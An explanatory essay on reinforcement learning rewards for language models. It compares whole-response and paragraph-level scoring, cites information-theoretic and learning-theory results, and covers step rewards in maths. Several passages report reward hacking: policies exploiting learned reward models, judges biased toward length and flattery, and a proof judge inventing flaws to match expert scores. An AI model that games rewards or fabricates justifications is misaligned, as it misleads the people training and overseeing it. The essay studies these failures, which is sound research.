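| A mark from 0 to 5 for each paragraph | 15.5 |
| Pass or fail on four qualities in each paragraph | 24 |

Feedback reaches the limits in the last four rows only if every outcome is equally likely. If each of the 24 checks in the last row passed 90% of the time, independently of the others, they would carry about 11 bits in total.

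A total mark can carry almost twice as many bits as are needed to pick out one paragraph out of six, and still not show which paragraph is faulty. Six marks from 0 to 5 can add up to 25 in 252 ways, and the marks for the answer with the tenfold dose are only one of them.

The number of bits in a reward is a poor guide to what the policy can learn from it. A developer could record all 24 pass-or-fail marks in a single number below 16.8 million by writing each mark as a binary digit. But GRPO uses only how far a score lies above or below the others in its group, and that distance would be meaningless for numbers built this way.

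### The argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

The philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford AI governance group AIGI, he estimates that each token of pre-training text provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it gets less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. On long agent tasks, it may get less than 1 bit per million.

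At about 3 bits per token, a 6,400-token report would provide about 19,200 bits as pre-training text, but at most 1 bit as a response graded pass or fail. The gap is widest when the policy rarely succeeds. If it finds the right answer 1% of the time, seeing that answer provides 6.6 bits, while a pass-or-fail result provides 0.08 bits on average.

Ord's figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the available information. Knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is also much less useful than knowing whether a task succeeded. Ord suggests partial credit to raise the limit, since a 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still produce great depth in the areas it targets, but that the shortage of information will limit breadth.

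The comparison with pre-training doesn't help much in deciding whether to score paragraphs separately. Even 24 bits of reward for a 6,400-token report is only 1/800 of the 19,200 bits from pre-training. Both whole-response and section rewards can improve a policy despite supplying so few bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how well training works.

### Why a few bits can be enough

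One reply is that the bits in a reward concern the goal itself, unlike most of the bits in a text. An example answer about a drug contains the correct dose, but also hundreds of wording choices that make no difference to the patient. A model trained to imitate the answer has to learn those choices as well as the dose.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the features that affect the reward are correlated with it, so their effects add up as the policy samples more responses, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel.

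A model can still learn to avoid a fault in one paragraph from the total mark alone, but it learns more slowly than it would if that paragraph had its own mark, and much more slowly if the fault is small. Suppose a wrong dose lowers the total by 5 points, and the other paragraphs make the total vary with a standard deviation of 5. With eight responses that have the wrong dose and eight that have the right one, the expected gap between the two averages is two standard errors, which is usually enough to notice. If the wrong dose lowers the total by only 1 point, it takes 200 responses of each kind to reach two standard errors. A mark for the dose paragraph alone would show the problem at once.

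Morris and colleagues tested how few parameters they could train and still improve a model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With 13 trainable parameters (26 bytes in total), GRPO raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the model to imitate example solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

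This is striking evidence that a small, well-aimed update can be enough, but the model could already solve most of the problems, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar ones in pre-training. In a second set of experiments, with a different training setup, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and the version with 13 trained parameters scored 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from learning how to present an answer. The example solutions also came from outside the model, so the comparison measures more than the effect of irrelevant detail.

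*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a larger demonstration. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, was rewarded only for correct final answers and the right format. Its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without any reward for particular steps. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 responses, so the correctness reward carried at most 5.3 million bits, one per response. That is tiny compared with pre-training, but R1-Zero started from a large pre-trained model that already solved some of the problems, so there were correct answers to reinforce.

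### When the reward measures the wrong thing

The reply depends on the reward measuring what the developer wants. A program can check a maths answer almost perfectly, but no program can check a long medical answer or a research report that well.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies came to exploit them in large-scale training. It used learned rewards for helpfulness and safety in the final R1 model, but only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, the rule-based reward had stayed useful for more than 10,000 steps.

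A judge's random errors reduce the information in its choices. If it picks the better of two answers with accuracy $a$, and either is equally likely to be better, each choice carries $1 - H(a)$ bits about which one is better. At 90% accuracy, that is 0.53 bits. At 60%, as for the earlier judge that overlooks errors in the middle of a response, it is 0.03 bits, about one-eighteenth as much. More labels can make up for the lost information.

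More comparisons can't make up for a biased judge. A judge that always prefers the longer answer supplies a full bit with every choice, but that bit only indicates which answer is longer. Collecting more of its choices trains the policy to write longer answers more reliably. The flattery in the April 2025 ChatGPT update and the undeserved points from GPT-4o-mini's rubric marking are closer to this kind of bias than to random noise.

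So the reply is convincing for maths and code, but much weaker for long open-ended answers. Finer rewards won't necessarily solve the problem. A judge that overrates padding will probably overrate it in every paragraph, so scoring paragraphs separately would reward padding more precisely. Finer rewards correct a bias only if they add information the overall score missed, such as a check of each claim against a source.

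### What theory says about whole-response labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the reward is accurate, a model can lose surprisingly little by learning from only the total reward instead of a reward for each step. They consider a fixed set of past attempts, each with $H$ steps and labelled only with its total reward. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, then uses them to train a policy.

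A model can learn how parts of a response affect its score even when it sees only the total. Suppose a response with a plain opening and the right dose scores 8, one with a plain opening and the wrong dose scores 3, and one with an anecdotal opening and the right dose scores 9. If the total is the sum of the paragraphs' scores, the wrong dose must lower it by 5 points and the anecdote must raise it by 1, although nobody scored either paragraph separately. The model can also predict that a response with an anecdote and the wrong dose would score 4.

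The theorem limits the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$. With high probability,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted step rewards, and $n$ is the number of labelled attempts. The learner chooses among $|\mathcal{R}|$ possible reward functions, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. If the number of steps doubles, keeping the error the same takes eight times as many attempts.

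The most important quantity is $C(\pi)$, which measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. For each action in each situation, divide how often the policy takes it by how often it appears in the data; $C(\pi)$ is the largest of these ratios. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the data come from random choices. A policy with a fixed choice at each step takes those actions twice as often as the data do, so $C(\pi)$ is 2. But it produces its full sequence of 20 choices about a million times as often ($2^{20}$). Earlier analyses tended to depend on this full-sequence ratio, which made learning from whole-response labels look impractical for long tasks.

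Jia and colleagues avoid that ratio by showing that errors in the fitted rewards can't easily cancel out. An overestimate early in an attempt might cancel an underestimate later. But if many different beginnings and endings pass through the same situation, they occur in many combinations, and the errors can't cancel in all of them. So if the fitted rewards match the totals well, the errors on each side of that situation must be nearly constant. They conclude from this that any advantage of step labels in practice probably comes from the limitations of training algorithms.

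The theorem has demanding assumptions. The total must be the sum of the step rewards, the true reward function must be among the candidates, and the data must cover what the new policy will do. Even when these hold, the theorem recovers only one reward per step, which doesn't separate accuracy from style.

The coverage assumption is a serious problem for language models. When each token counts as a step, the situation is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two ratios then become essentially the same, and the advantage of their result disappears. A real reward model may recognise a wrong dose in many different contexts, but the theorem doesn't show how well. It also doesn't cover GRPO, which never estimates step rewards.

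A "surprisingly small" difference can still mean collecting many more attempts. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) analyze tasks with $H$ steps, where each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a learner that sees only total rewards may need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. The corresponding lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For a six-section report, counting each section as a step, the extra factor of $H$ would mean about six times as many reports if the constants are similar.

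But each report with step labels has six labels, so by this estimate the two approaches need about the same total number of labels. The better choice then depends on how much work each label takes. CH-Wang and colleagues found that highlighting good and bad spans took annotators only 9% longer than choosing between two responses, which favours collecting the more detailed labels. If a program can check the final answer with almost no effort, whole-response labels are more attractive.

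Learning can be much harder when one failure ruins the whole attempt. Ren and Xie consider a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, like a combination lock that doesn't show which dial is wrong. In their worst case, coming within 1/8 of the best success rate on a task with $H$ steps takes at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts. That is 16 attempts for six steps and 262,144 for 20. A rubric that gives credit only when a response meets every criterion has the same structure, although a policy that already passes fairly often doesn't face this worst case.

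These results all concern a fixed set of past attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that collect their own data, as PPO and GRPO do. They give an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards under similar assumptions. They also give a two-step problem where the number of attempts needed to learn from totals grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, but only with the square of that number when each step is rewarded. They also show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail badly, because the policy may never visit the places where the model is wrong. Standard RLHF also fits its reward model first, though it starts from a pre-trained policy and explores much less.

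### Step rewards in mathematics

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that, in mathematics, reward models trained on the correctness of each step did better than those trained on whole solutions. This held at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement at about 8%. But these reward models judged finished solutions, so the result doesn't show that a policy trained on step rewards would do better.

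DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early in the development of R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons: it was hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and a learned step reward invited reward hacking. The first two reasons apply at least as strongly to prose. R1-Zero's success shows that final-answer rewards can work very well, but accurate step rewards might still have helped.

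A more recent comparison favours step rewards, at least for a very small model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing too many steps. They used GPT-4o to help analyse the errors, and their figures on valid reasoning come from a sample of 45 questions.

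| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1 | 56 |
| Final answer only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3 | not given |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4 | not given |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1 | 60 |
| Steps only | 63.7 | 22 |

Scoring each step raised accuracy by 10 points over scoring only the final answer. But the method averaged the step scores before the update, so the policy still received one number per response. The gain is evidence that a single number works better when it draws on more information about the response, but it isn't evidence that assigning credit to individual steps helps.

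The results for reasoning are less encouraging. The paper's figures for valid reasoning are 22% after training on steps alone and 40% after training on the final answer, although the abstract says that training on steps alone did better. On the same 45 questions, the step-trained model also had a smaller share of steps that matched the reference (64% against 77%), even though its reward was based on that share. It wrote much longer solutions, which may explain both results. The sample is small, and the low score for the 10% mixture suggests that results may vary between training runs.

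Larger models also seem to benefit from some information about steps. In the GRPO-VPS experiments on maths, most of the improvement came from final-answer rewards, and rewards for progress added about 3 points of accuracy.

### Can a judge learn to find faults from overall labels?

A judge might also learn to examine individual steps without seeing step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes out its thoughts about a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct. If the prediction depends on which steps are valid, rewarding correct predictions favours thoughts that track the steps. This fails if the model can use a shortcut to guess the verdict, or if training doesn't make its predictions accurate.

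The argument also assumes that the overall verdict depends closely on the individual steps. A single invalid step usually ruins a proof, but a report with one false paragraph can still deserve a high mark. A judge of long prose could therefore predict overall marks quite well without learning to find the false paragraph.

DeepSeek ran into a related problem when it trained a model to judge proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The judge listed a proof's faults and gave it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, with a reward for matching the score from human experts. It could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second judge to check whether the listed faults were real, and added its verdict to the reward. The average quality of the first judge's analyses, as measured by the second judge, rose from 0.85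 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The true gain may be smaller, since the second judge was also part of the training. Still, the initial 0.85 suggests that a judge can learn a good deal about finding faults from overall scores alone, though the rise suggests it can't learn everything that way.

The model that wrote the proofs still learned from one number per response. It had to assess its own work after each proof, and the reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof with an honest, accurate assessment received 0.24, but the same proof received nothing if the model claimed it was fully correct. Because GRPO applied the combined score to every token, an honest assessment also raised the advantage of the bad proof before it. OpenAI avoids this problem by rewarding confessions separately. Even so, with an extensive search over candidate proofs,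 the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.
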